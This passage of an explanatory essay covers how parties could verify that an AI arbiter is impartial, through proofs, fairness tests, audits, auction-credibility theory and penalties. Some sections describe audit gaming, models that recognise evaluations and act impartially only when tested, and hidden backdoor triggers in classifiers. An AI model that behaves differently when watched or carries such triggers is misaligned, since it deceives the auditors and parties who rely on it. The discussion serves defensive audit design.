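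The parties could require the operator to rent the protected machine from a large data centre with no stake in building disputes. The operator would then have to break into the data centre or bribe its staff, which seems unlikely for $40,000. Attestation of this kind is weaker than a proof, but it is probably the most practical evidence about a secret arbiter until provers can hide the weights and handle a full case file.

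### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof system with none of these limits would cover a case file of any length, every word of the award and the seed, while hiding the weights perfectly. A client who checked the proof would know that the committed model decided the dispute. But the proof would be just as valid if the client's photographs never reached the prompt, so the client would also have to compare the prompt with what they submitted.

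Nor does the proof show that the model is impartial. An operator that had trained it to favour builders could supply equally valid proofs.

A proof can, however, connect the client's case to tests that someone else has run. Anchuri and colleagues describe fairwashing, a fraud in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and uses a biased one for everyone else. An auditor can guard against this by demanding a proof with every test answer. If the client's award comes with a proof for the same commitment, the auditor's findings apply to the model that decided the $40,000 dispute. The auditor must still design tests that would expose a preference for builders.

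## Testing whether the model itself is impartial

To find out whether the committed model in the $40,000 dispute favours builders, an auditor has to give it cases and study its verdicts. This requires defining favouritism precisely enough to measure it.

### Comparing groups

Measures of group fairness compare how a model treats two sets of people. Let s = 0 stand for builders who use the operator often and s = 1 for builders who don't. Let v = 1 if the arbiter rules for the builder, and y = 1 if the builder deserved to win. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, use two measures of this kind:

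statistical parity gap = |P(v = 1 | s = 0) − P(v = 1 | s = 1)|

equal opportunity gap = |P(v = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(v = 1 | y = 1, s = 1)|

The statistical parity gap is the difference between the two groups' win rates. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among builders who deserved to win. An auditor could also compare what share of each group's wins were correct. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) measures bias in a related way, by comparing a judge's confidence with how often people agreed with it in each group.

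These measures usually conflict. Suppose 80 of every 100 frequent customers deserve to be paid, but only 40 of every 100 other builders do. An arbiter that accepts 90 percent of good claims and 10 percent of bad ones from both groups has no equal opportunity gap. Frequent customers win 74 cases in 100, 72 of them correctly, while other builders win 42, 36 of them correctly. The parity gap is 32 points, and 97 percent of the frequent customers' wins are correct, compared with 86 percent of the other builders' wins. Closing either of these gaps would mean treating equally good or equally bad claims differently. Alexandra Chouldechova and, independently, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published proofs in 2016 that some such conflict is unavoidable when the groups differ in how often they deserve to win and the decision-maker makes mistakes.

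Equal opportunity suits arbitration better than parity, because a party with a good case should have the same chance of winning whoever they are. But an auditor can measure equal opportunity only on cases where someone knows the right answer.

### The party-swap test

Individual fairness requires an arbiter to treat similar cases similarly. If p(x) is the probability that it rules for the builder on case file x, one common definition is

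|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′),

where d is a measure of how much two files differ in ways that should matter, and L limits how sharply the verdict may respond. People could argue for ever about the value of d for two real disputes. The party-swap test avoids the argument by using two files that differ only in who the parties are. Then d = 0, and the arbiter has to treat them alike.

In the builder's case, the auditor exchanges the names throughout the file. The homeowner's name now belongs to whoever built the extension, and the builder's name to whoever owns the house. The contract terms, dates and photographs stay the same, so if the contractor won before, the contractor should win again. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, measure the result over N cases as

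flip rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[M(xᵢ) ≠ M(swap(xᵢ))],

where the term in the sum is 1 if the swap changes the verdict and 0 if it doesn't. To look for favouritism towards one customer, the auditor could instead replace the builder's name with that of a builder the operator has never dealt with.

Basu and Chakraborty found that about 5 percent of verdicts changed between 300 pairs of cases that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym. In their main experiment, 11 models decided invented cases in ten fields, including lending, hiring and criminal justice. Changing names or other demographic details changed 2.2 percent of verdicts on average, less than trivial rewording did. Replacing a prestigious source with a less prestigious one changed 5.8 percent overall and 22.6 percent in finance. The client may therefore be at greater risk from relying on a local handyman's report against a chartered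 surveyor's than from having an unfamiliar name. Each model decided only about ten cases of each type in each field, so the results are weak evidence about any one model.

If the weights are public, the client can run the test on their own case. Suppose the client makes 20 trivially reworded copies of the file, and the builder wins 14 of them under the original names but 5 after the swap. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in a hundred times.

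Exchanging names leaves other signs of identity in place, such as a letterhead or a lawyer's prose, but auditors can change those too. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tests models on real court documents by altering legally irrelevant facts while changing as little else as possible. Basu and Chakraborty also tried a remedy in which the model only enters the relevant facts in a form, and a fixed set of rules then decides the outcome. Flip rates fell for seven of nine models, but GPT-5.2's rose from 3.7 to 6.2 percent, probably because it filled in the form inconsistently. It would also be hard to write fixed rules for a term like "workmanlike".

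### Order, length and tone

Most research on language models as judges asks them to choose the better of two answers, because AI companies use models to grade other models. The oldest worry is that a judge may prefer an answer because it comes first or second. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) counted the verdicts that changed when they swapped the answers, then subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same text again. Order changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts for two models from 2024, but at most 6 for each of five models from 2026.

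Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found more variation in *Reliability without Validity*. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models and measured how far the win rate for one position was from 50 percent, which ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for giving the same verdicts on repeated runs, yet favoured one position by more than 10 points. A client who reran such an arbiter would usually get the same verdict and might mistake that for fairness.

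Order matters more in close legal cases. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had disagreed. They had AI models write arguments for both sides and asked 20 models or model set-ups to decide. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 percent of trials, and in 11 to 18 percent for the large commercial models. Only eight of the 20 leaned consistently towards the first or second party, so much of the effect was instability. An operator who chose the order after seeing the case could exploit either a consistent lean or instability. The contract could require the operator to run every case in both orders and name a person to decide when the verdicts differ.

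Suttle and Lillis also measured how much a better advocate helps. They assigned the AI advocates to sides at random, so the merits of the cases could not explain who won. The most persuasive advocate beat the least persuasive one 63 percent of the time before some judges and more than 90 percent before others. For the large commercial models, the figure was between 66 and 79 percent. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a judge should be open to argument, but much of the persuasion may come from style. Giving the advocates the arguments that the real lawyers had used should have helped the weaker ones catch up. The gap did narrow for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. The builder can more easily afford a good advocate than a client with a single dispute, because it can spread the cost over many disputes.

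The evidence on length looks contradictory. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and its chance of winning, at most 0.011 for any model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports scores for three of the same models of +0.44 (Llama 3.3-70B), +0.40 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and −0.12 (Claude Sonnet 4), where a positive score means a preference for longer answers. The most likely explanation is that Norman and colleagues used existing answers of different lengths, while *Judging the Judges* used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Lukassen and colleagues also padded answers, and found that all five of their 2026 models scored padded answers lower. An auditor who wants to know whether long submissions help builders should therefore pad and trim real submissions to this arbiter, since results from other material may not apply.

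Tone may be a bigger problem for the client. Lukassen and colleagues found that emotional wording and invented citations sway the 2026 models at least as much as the older ones. They also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without giving reasons. A typical one's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 percent when the better answer was written in an emotional tone. The emotional versions may also have been less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. An operator might be tempted to use one of these systems because they cost about one thirty-seventh as much per judgment as the 2026 language models. A homeowner who wrote angrily about a ruined ceiling could then lose partly because of the anger.

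### A preference for familiar text or for one side

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. This would matter if the builder drafted submissions with the same model that the arbiter uses. The evidence for it is mixed. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models that handle both images and text tended to score their own answers higher. *Judging the Judges* found that judges differed in their preferences and didn't always favour their own model family.

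A model's judgment can also depend on the form of the question. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-70B to score answers separately and to compare them in pairs. The two methods disagreed in 23 percent of pairs about which answer, if either, was better. An auditor therefore has to test the arbiter with the exact procedure it uses in real disputes.

The clearest example of a model favouring one side comes from disputes over domain names, where a trademark holder can file a complaint to take a web address away from its owner. *Discovering Significant Topics from Legal Decisions with Selective Inference* (2024) lists what the complainant must show: the address is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, the address's owner has no legitimate interest in it, and the owner registered and used it in bad faith.

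*DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on 351 such disputes from 2021 in which the owner had contested the complaint. Human panels had ruled for the complainant in 234 of them (66.7 percent). All three models leaned towards complainants. Mistral-7B named the complainant as the stronger party in all but two disputes, yet its accuracy was still 67 percent, the same as a rule that the complainant always wins. In the best set-up, the model had to weigh each argument before deciding. Its overall accuracy was 72 percent, but it identified only 31 percent of the cases that owners had won. These figures imply that it identified about 92 percent of the complainants' wins, an equal opportunity gap of about 60 points between the two sides.

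The party-swap test would miss this bias, because a file with the names exchanged still has a complainant and an owner. An auditor could find it by writing pairs of disputes, in which the builder clearly deserves to win the first and a changed fact makes the client deserve to win the second. The auditor would then compare the model's error rates on the two versions.

Larger and newer models may not share this leaning. The human rulings are also an imperfect standard, since critics have long argued that the procedure's rules favour complainants. If the critics are right, a model that matched every panel would reproduce that bias.

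### How many cases a test needs

If swapping names flips a share p of verdicts, the chance that n randomly chosen cases reveal at least one flip is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

| Share of cases with the fault | Cases needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
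| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

By the same rule, an auditor who finds no flips in 300 cases can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of such cases would flip.

However, one flip in 59 cases proves little if trivial rewording also flips 5 percent of verdicts. If the swap really flips 8 percent, the auditor would need about 1,060 swapped cases and as many reworded ones to distinguish that rate from 5 percent. This assumes the auditor accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 20 percent risk of missing the difference.

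An auditor needs fewer cases when looking at the direction of the flips, because random flips should help each side about equally. If replacing a frequent customer's name flips 50 verdicts, and 35 of them originally favoured that customer, an impartial model would produce such a lopsided result only about 1 time in 300.

A fault that occurs in one of every 10,000 cases would affect an arbiter with 500 cases a year about once every twenty years. That hardly matters if the fault occurs at random, but it matters a great deal if the operator knows how to cause it.

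### Certificates for secret models

An auditor can test a secret model by demanding a zero-knowledge proof with every answer, so that the operator cannot substitute another model. An early system of this kind, designed by Franzese and colleagues, cut the number of answers needing proof from a million to 7,600, but each proof was slow. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the system would take almost four days (343,000 seconds) to certify LeNet, a small neural network with 62,000 parameters. A system by Yadav and colleagues proves individual fairness, but took several minutes for a network with only 130 parameters.

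Zhang and colleagues built FairZK to avoid proving individual answers. It works on models whose input is a list of numbers, such as a loan applicant's income and debts. The prover starts from public statistics about two groups of applicants. For each number, the statistics give the difference between the groups' averages and the furthest anyone is from their own group's average. FairZK then calculates how much each layer of the network could magnify those differences.

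Suppose the groups differ by 0.01, ignoring variation within each group. The model's first layer can at most double a difference, and its second can at most triple it. The final step, which turns a score into a probability, passes on at most a quarter of the difference. The gap in the output is therefore at most 0.01 × 2 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.015. The real calculation includes the variation within groups and gives an upper bound on the statistical parity gap. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the operator calculated this bound correctly from the committed weights.

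The largest network that FairZK certified has 47 million parameters, and certifying it took 343 seconds. FairZK's guarantee covers any population that fits the public statistics, whereas a test covers only the cases the auditor tried. But the guarantee needs numerical inputs with published averages, and a dispute over a leaking roof doesn't come in that form. A language model with 32 billion parameters is also nearly 700 times larger than the largest network certified. Finally, FairZK certifies parity, which a fair arbiter may have to violate if one group brings better claims. A certificate for a language-model arbiter would therefore still have to depend on test cases.

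### Over 99 percent in the audit, under 30 percent afterwards

A certificate based on test cases can be cryptographically valid and still be misleading. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, studied what a dishonest provider can do if it sees the auditor's test data before committing to a model. They produced a model that was more than 99 percent accurate on the audit data but less than 30 percent accurate on fresh data from the same source.

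The proofs correctly established that the committed model had answered the test cases well. But the auditor wanted to know how the model would do on cases it had not seen, and the provider had made sure that performance on the test cases would not predict this.

The same approach defeated fairness audits. On three standard datasets, Luck and colleagues made models whose parity gap was close to 0 in the audit and close to 1, the largest possible value, on new data. The attack worked even when the provider knew only a small part of the audit data. Common statistical tests that compare the provider's training data with the audit data didn't reliably expose the fraud.

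Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six offered no protection, and the other three didn't fully specify their procedure but proposed using public datasets, which a provider could study beforehand. The systems by Franzese and by Yadav were among the three that resisted the attack, and both keep checking the model while it is in use. FairZK, which was not one of the nine, uses no test cases that a provider could learn in advance, but its guarantee would fail if the provider could supply false statistics.

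Most of these experiments used decision trees, simple models that sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. Luck and colleagues did not attack a language model, but the weakness arises because a model can learn the test cases in advance, and a language model can do that too.

Suppose a consumer group publishes 1,000 sample disputes, and the operator trains its arbiter to decide only those disputes impartially. The arbiter earns a certificate, and a valid proof later shows that the certified model wrote the client's award. The client could check every step and still lose because the model favours builders in every dispute outside the sample.

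### Commit first, then choose the cases

The cure is to make the test cases independent of the model. Luck and colleagues set out the order:

1. The operator publishes a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor draws fresh test cases at random and reveals them.
3. The operator proves that the committed model meets the agreed standard on those cases.

Once the model is fixed, the operator can no longer fit it to the test. A generally bad model can then pass only if the auditor draws unusually easy cases, and the chance of that shrinks quickly as the sample grows. The probability that the error rate in n random cases differs from the true rate by more than δ is at most 2e^(−2nδ²). With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, this bound is below 1 in 1,000.

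To avoid failing good models by chance, the auditor passes any model whose measured error rate is at most δ above the standard. If the standard is 5 percent, a pass on 10,000 cases means the true rate is almost certainly at most 9 percent. With 40,000 cases and δ = 0.01, the limit falls to 7 percent. Luck and colleagues derive a similar guarantee for the parity gap.

An arbiter with 500 disputes a year can't supply 10,000 real ones, so the auditor would have to write most of them, and the guarantee would cover only disputes that resemble the test cases. Proving the answers is also difficult if the model is secret. A party-swap test on 10,000 cases needs 20,000 answers, and Solberg estimates that about that many Sable proofs would reveal the model's weights completely. FlashProve hides the weights but can't handle a case file of ordinary length.

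Each set of test cases works only once, because the operator has seen them after that and could train its next model on them. Luck and colleagues think it unlikely that any audit can be secure if it relies on public test data or reuses data that the provider has largely learned.

The operator might also submit one bad model after another until one passes by luck. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, the chance that at least one of a thousand passes is about 63 percent. The auditor should therefore record every audit in a public log before it begins, so that the failures appear alongside the pass.

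The operator may also try to get the cases from the auditor in advance. To make that harder, the auditor could prepare many more cases than the test needs, publish a commitment to the full pool, and use a public randomness beacon to pick the sample after the operator has committed to its model.

### When the arbiter behaves differently in tests

An arbiter's operator can cheat an audit the way Volkswagen cheated laboratory emissions tests, by selling diesel cars with software that detected the tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Proofs can stop the operator from sending the auditor's cases to a better model, but they don't prevent every trick like this. If the proof covers the model's weights but not its prompt, the operator can use neutral instructions for the auditor and add a line about trusting contractors in real disputes.

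The model might also recognise a test without any help from the operator. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) showed that leading models could tell tests from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model might recognise an invented dispute by its tidy facts, round sums or lack of irrelevant emails. If it had learned to be impartial only when it detected a test, it would still pass with valid proofs, because the weights and the prompt would be the same in tests and in real disputes.

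Real cases are the best defence against this. After a dispute closes, an auditor could rerun the file with the names exchanged, and the model would have little sign that anything was different. The parties would have to agree to let the auditor see their papers. Lukassen and colleagues say that nobody should use tests like theirs to certify a judge as fair. Their tests used one artificial sentence to give an identity, such as "refugee", to the AI assistant whose answer was being judged, but they note that real documents show identity in subtler ways, such as through dialect or choice of topic.

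Deliberately hidden triggers are even harder to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that whoever supplies a classifier can add a secret trigger that no practical amount of black-box testing (giving the model inputs and looking at its outputs) will find.

Their construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model behaves exactly like the original unless the input contains a valid signature, in which case it gives the answer the key holder wants. An auditor without the key would have to forge a signature to see any difference, and forging one is as hard as breaking the cryptography that protects bank transfers.

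In the builder's case, the signature could look like a long reference number on an invoice. The table of sample sizes doesn't help here, because 30 billion test cases would be as useless as 30,000. Someone who could read the whole program might notice the signature check. But Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that a trigger in certain simple kinds of model can stay hidden even from people who have all the weights and the training data.

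This result shows that such an attack is possible, but not that any operator has carried one out. Still, the parties can't rely on testing alone when the operator trained the model. They could use a model released before they signed the contract by someone with no stake in building disputes. They could also stop the trigger from reaching the model, for instance by having neutral software reword each submission and replace every reference number with a new one. The builder and the client would then have to check that the reworded version kept everything that mattered to their case.

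## Incentives: when an operator would gain by cheating unseen

The builder and the client would have less to check if the operator had nothing to gain by cheating. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to write rules that work when everyone follows their own interest. But most of its theory assumes that whoever runs the procedure will obey the rules regardless. In a standard model, an auctioneer announces the rules and obeys them, even after seeing bids that would make it profitable to break them. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, dropped that assumption and asked when an auctioneer would choose to obey the rules.

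### The invented bid of $99

In a sealed second-price auction, each bidder privately sends the auctioneer one bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders can safely bid what the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay.

Suppose the bids are $100 and $60. The winner should pay $60, but the auctioneer can invent a bid of $99 and charge that instead. The winner gets the item and a bill for $99, just as they would if someone had really bid $99, and the loser learns only that they lost.

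Akbarpour and Li say that an observation has an innocent explanation if an honest auctioneer could have produced it, given some set of bids from the other people. A departure from the rules is safe if every bidder's observation always has an innocent explanation. A mechanism is credible if

U(following the rules) ≥ U(d) for every safe departure d,

where U is what the auctioneer earns on average. A credible mechanism may still let the auctioneer cheat unseen, as long as cheating does not pay.

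Real auctioneers have used such opportunities. One in Connecticut admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot in a second-price sale. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out fake bids. Some online advertising auctioneers have raised their minimum prices after the bids came in.

### An auction can have two of three virtues

Akbarpour and Li proved that an auction that maximizes the seller's revenue cannot have all three of these properties: each bidder bids only once, honest bidding is the best strategy whatever the others do, and the auction is credible. It can have any two, and each pair corresponds to a familiar format.

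| Auction | One bid each | Honest bidding is best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so the auctioneer gains nothing by inventing a rival. But bidders have to guess how far below the item's true value they can safely bid.

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. The auctioneer can still pretend that a rival is bidding, but doesn't know how high the last bidder would go. Suppose bidders' values are equally likely to lie anywhere from $0 to $100, and the second-to-last bidder quits at $60. Selling at once earns $60. Pretending that the rival stays in until $70 earns $70 only if the last bidder values the item at $70 or more. The chance of that is 75 percent, so the trick earns $52.50 on average.

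The theorem rules out a fast, sealed, revenue-maximising auction in which neither side has a reason to be dishonest. It assumes that the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately, that only the winner pays, and that bidders' values are independent and come from the same well-behaved distribution. If all the bidders announced their bids publicly at the same moment, the problem would disappear.

### Commitments, fake bidders and fines

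Ferreira and Weinberg's *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) gets around this result by adding a second round. In the first round, bidders send commitments to their bids, and the auctioneer forwards those commitments to everyone. In the second, bidders open their commitments, and the usual second-price rule applies. The auctioneer can still invent bidders, but has to fix their bids before seeing any real ones.

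The remaining danger is that the auctioneer can leave a fake commitment unopened. The rules have to cover unopened commitments, because honest bidders sometimes lose their connection. Stopping the auction whenever this happened would let anyone sabotage it by committing and disappearing, and if the auction restarted, the auctioneer would already know some of the bids. The obvious rule is to ignore any bid that nobody opens.

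Ferreira and Weinberg show how the auctioneer could exploit that rule. Suppose there is one real buyer, who values the item at $1 or $2 with equal probability, and the minimum price is $1. An honest auctioneer earns $1. A dishonest one commits to a fake bid of $2. If the buyer bid $2, the auctioneer opens the fake bid, the tie goes to the buyer, and the price is $2. If the buyer bid $1, the auctioneer leaves the fake bid sealed and collects $1. The dishonest auctioneer therefore earns $1.50 on average.

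Their remedy is to fine anyone who fails to open a commitment and give the money to the winner. With a $1 fine, the auctioneer still earns $2 when the buyer bids $2. But when the buyer bids $1, the auctioneer pays $1 to hide the fake bid, which cancels the $1 from the sale. Average earnings fall back to $1, so the auctioneer gains nothing from the fake bid.

The necessary fine depends on how often bidders place very high values on the item. If high values become rare at least as quickly as in an exponential distribution, a fine equal to the best minimum price for a single buyer is enough, however many bidders there are. But for some distributions, no fine is enough. Suppose the chance that a buyer values the item at more than x dollars is 1/x. An honest auctioneer earns $1 on average. A dishonest one can commit to ten enormous fake bids of increasing size. If the real bid exceeds any of them,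 the auctioneer opens the fake bids below it and pays fines on the rest. This happens so seldom that the fines hardly matter, and the auctioneer's average earnings rise to at least $9.80.

Later papers closed some of these gaps. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2023) describes an attack in which the auctioneer hides bidder A from bidder B, gets A to reveal its bid, and then invents a rival for B whose bid depends on A's. To prevent this, bidders post every message publicly, for example on a blockchain. The fines then work for many distributions with more frequent high values, though still not for all. The paper also describes an ascending version by Essaidi and others that works for any distribution but has no upper limit on the number of rounds.

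Selling several items creates new ways to cheat. For instance, an auctioneer with five identical items could announce six and have a fake bidder win one. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (Ganesh and Zhang, 2025) proves that the deposits from the earlier papers still prevent profitable cheating in this and many similar settings. It also shows that smaller deposits can fail even with only one item.

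### How many people must compare notes

Akbarpour and Li count a departure from the rules as unsafe if one bidder alone can detect it. But participants can also share what they know, and *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2023) measures how many would have to do so to expose any departure, whether it comes from fraud or a mistake.

People have good reason to question how school admissions are run. An official audit in Chicago found that nearly 6,900 of more than 18,200 elementary-grade admissions broke the rules or lacked proper records. Some principals had favoured the children of school employees. In Boston, one student's tutor noticed a 2020 error that kept dozens of pupils from applying to selective schools.

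Two common admission rules differ greatly on this measure. Under Immediate Acceptance, schools first consider everyone who ranked them first and fill seats permanently before considering second choices. Under Deferred Acceptance, each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants and may drop them if someone with higher priority applies later.

A small example illustrates a proof in Grigoryan and Möller's *Auditability in School Choice*. Ann, Ben and Cy apply to three schools with one seat each.

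| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | North | South |
| Ben | South | North |
| Cy | East | North |

North's priority order is Ben, Cy, Ann, and South's is Ann, Cy, Ben. Everyone should get their first choice under either rule, but an official swaps Ann's and Ben's places.

Under Immediate Acceptance, Ann and Ben can prove that the rule was broken, because Ben, who ranked North second, got a seat there and Ann, who ranked it first, did not.

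Ann and Ben cannot tell that the official departed from Deferred Acceptance. If Cy had put North first, he would have displaced Ann there, Ann would then have displaced Ben at South, and Ben would have displaced Cy at North, leaving everyone with the places the official announced. Only Cy knows that he didn't put North first, and he got the school he wanted, so he has no reason to complain. With any number of applicants, some departures from Deferred Acceptance stay hidden unless every applicant's information is available.

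This also affects auditors who see only part of the records. Suppose there are 100 applicants and an auditor has a 90 percent chance of seeing each file. The auditor has an 81 percent chance of seeing both files in a given pair, but only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of seeing all 100.

Boston, New York and other cities adopted Deferred Acceptance because it lets parents safely list schools in their true order of preference. Under Immediate Acceptance, a family that lists a popular school first and doesn't get in may lose its second choice too. Grigoryan and Möller find a similar contrast in auctions. Two people can expose any departure from a first-price auction, but some departures from a second-price auction stay hidden unless all the bidders pool their information.

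### Secret rules that provably keep their promises

Sometimes the person running a mechanism has a good reason to hide its details. Goethe wanted to learn how much a publisher would pay for one of his poems, so he gave his lawyer a secret minimum price and asked the publisher for an offer. If the offer met the minimum, the publisher would pay only the minimum, so he had a reason to offer the full amount the poem was worth to him. But the lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount without revealing whether he would have paid more.

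Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), who tell this story in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, replace the lawyer with a commitment and zero-knowledge proofs, much as Kroll and colleagues did for the visa lottery. Before anyone takes part, the designer also proves that the mechanism has certain properties, for example that participants gain nothing by lying, so people can confirm their incentives. Beyond these properties and the result, they learn nothing about the mechanism, even afterwards. The method works only for properties that someone can state mathematically, so it could not certify that a language model judges roofs fairly.

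### From auctions to arbiters

None of these papers studies arbitration, so applying them to the builder's dispute takes some extrapolation. The closest match is the middleman in Akbarpour and Li's paper who quotes the buyer a higher price than the seller asked and keeps the difference. An arbiter that tries to settle a case before judging it could do the same. Suppose the builder privately agrees to accept $24,000 and the client privately agrees to pay $30,000. If the money passes through the operator's account, the operator could report a different settlement to each side and keep $6,000. Each report would look honest on its own, but a phone call between the builder and the client would expose the cheating.

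Goethe's scheme suggests a remedy. The operator commits to a secret figure, say $27,000, before it asks either side for its limit. If the builder would take that much or less and the client would pay that much or more, they settle at $27,000, and the operator opens the commitment to both. Neither can improve the figure by misstating their limit. If they don't settle, the figure can stay secret and won't influence the hearing.

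Cheating is harder to detect in an ordinary verdict. A win for the builder nearly always has an innocent explanation, because the model may have rated the builder's case stronger. The builder and the client would not detect cheating by comparing their awards, since both received the same one. A fixed prompt, an agreed seed and a complete log rule out some innocent explanations. If the weights are also public and a reproducible run favors the client, an operator that announces a win for the builder has no innocent explanation.

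The contract can also reduce what the operator gains from cheating. It could send each dispute to an operator chosen at random from a list approved by both builders' and consumers' groups. The builder then couldn't reward a friendly operator by naming it in the next contract. Some incentive would remain, because the builders' group might still push to have unfriendly operators removed from the list. An operator with nothing to gain from cheating may also have little reason to be careful.

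### When cheating does not pay

Penalties can deter an operator that still stands to gain. Let g be its gain from rigging a case without getting caught, q its chance of getting caught, and F the penalty. If a caught operator also loses the gain, rigging the case earns it

(1 − q)g − qF

on average. Cheating therefore does not pay when (1 − q)g < qF, which is the same as F > g(1 − q)/q.

Suppose a verdict for the builder is worth $2,000 to the operator in future business, and an auditor checks 5 percent of cases at random. If the auditor recognises every rigged case they check, the penalty must exceed $38,000 to deter cheating. If they miss half of them, the chance of detection, q, falls to 2.5 percent and the penalty must exceed $78,000.

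An operator that rigs many cases is much easier to catch. With n rigged cases, the chance that a 5 percent audit includes at least one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The last column below assumes that the auditor recognises every rigged case and, after finding one, checks all the others, so the operator loses every gain.

| Rigged cases | Chance of catching at least one | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent | $38,000 |
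| 10 | 40 percent | about $29,800 |
| 50 | 92 percent | about $8,300 |

An operator that rigs a single case is the hardest to deter. Auditing 5 percent of cases protects clients well against routine cheating but gives little protection when the operator wants to rig only one. The auditor could therefore check more of the cases in which the operator has most to gain. If the auditor checked half the cases involving frequent customers, a penalty of just over $2,000 would be enough to deter cheating in them. The operator must also log its cases before the auditor randomly selects which ones to check, or it could cheat only in those the auditor didn't select.

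The penalty won't deter an operator who cannot pay it, so the contract should require a deposit held by a third party. False alarms would also penalize honest operators. An operator with 500 cases a year would face about 25 audits. If one audit in 1,000 wrongly found cheating, an honest operator would lose $950 a year on average to a $38,000 penalty. The operator could afford that, but not the losses if audits regularly mistook ordinary rounding differences between machines for cheating.

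### Why people who distrust each other might accept an arbiter

Accepting an arbiter does not require much trust in it. Suppose the client has a 70 percent chance of keeping the $40,000 before any honest judge, and that going to court would cost $15,000 while the arbiter costs $2,000. Court is then worth $13,000 to the client on average, and an honest arbiter $26,000. If the arbiter is rigged, the client loses and still pays the $2,000 fee. With a probability c that it is rigged, it is worth

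$26,000 − $28,000 × c.

This is more than court offers as long as c is below about 46 percent. A sensible client might therefore accept an arbiter they think has an almost even chance of being rigged, so an operator cannot cite high take-up as evidence that people think it is fair.

The operator's willingness to post a deposit is better evidence. An honest operator would lose the deposit only through a false alarm, while one that plans to rig fifty cases would have a 92 percent chance of losing it. A builder who expects to win on the merits also has little reason to oppose audits, so the client should be more suspicious if the builder refuses them.

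Software agents that make contracts for their owners could be more demanding than homeowners. An agent could check the hashes, the log and any proof in every case, and reject contracts whose arbiter doesn't supply them. Agents acting for different clients could compare records automatically, which would expose some deviations that no single client could see. But a client's agent might come from the company that runs the arbiter, or from one that earns a commission for recommending it. An agent has no money of its own, so its owner would have to back any deposit.

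Agents could not safely settle the matter by majority vote. Ferreira and Weinberg point out that an online auctioneer could create thousands of fake bidders, which defeats any procedure that relies on most participants being honest. An operator could likewise fill a jury of software agents with fake members.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues argued in 2025 that a capable language model could act as the trusted third party for people who distrust each other, handling their private information in tasks too complex for current cryptography. Their design restricts what goes in and out of the model and prevents it from keeping anything afterwards. Those restrictions protect secrets, but the people involved still need evidence that the right model is running and that it judges well.

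*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade et al., 2026) proposes adding financial incentives to a language model's judgments. People bet on questions such as which AI model is better at a task, and they can submit evidence to help settle the bet. The language model accepts or rejects each piece of evidence and gives its reasons. Anyone who thinks it made a mistake can stake money to challenge the decision, and the model then decides again after reading the objection. Challengers get their stake back with a small reward if they succeed and lose it if they fail.

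Hossain and colleagues chose a model over a panel of users because the users may have bets on the result. They argue that a trader who knows the model was wrong will expect to profit from a challenge, while others will have no reason to make one. Challenges work only if the model reverses its wrong decisions, but it may have the same bias the second time. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the model is a central point of failure but expect this to matter less as models improve.

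Even with better models, the platform would have an incentive to make challenges fail, because it runs the model and keeps the money from failed challenges. Ferreira and Weinberg avoided this problem by giving the fines to the winning bidder instead of the auctioneer. An arbiter's operator should likewise never keep the deposit of a client who loses a challenge.

### Who pays for the checks

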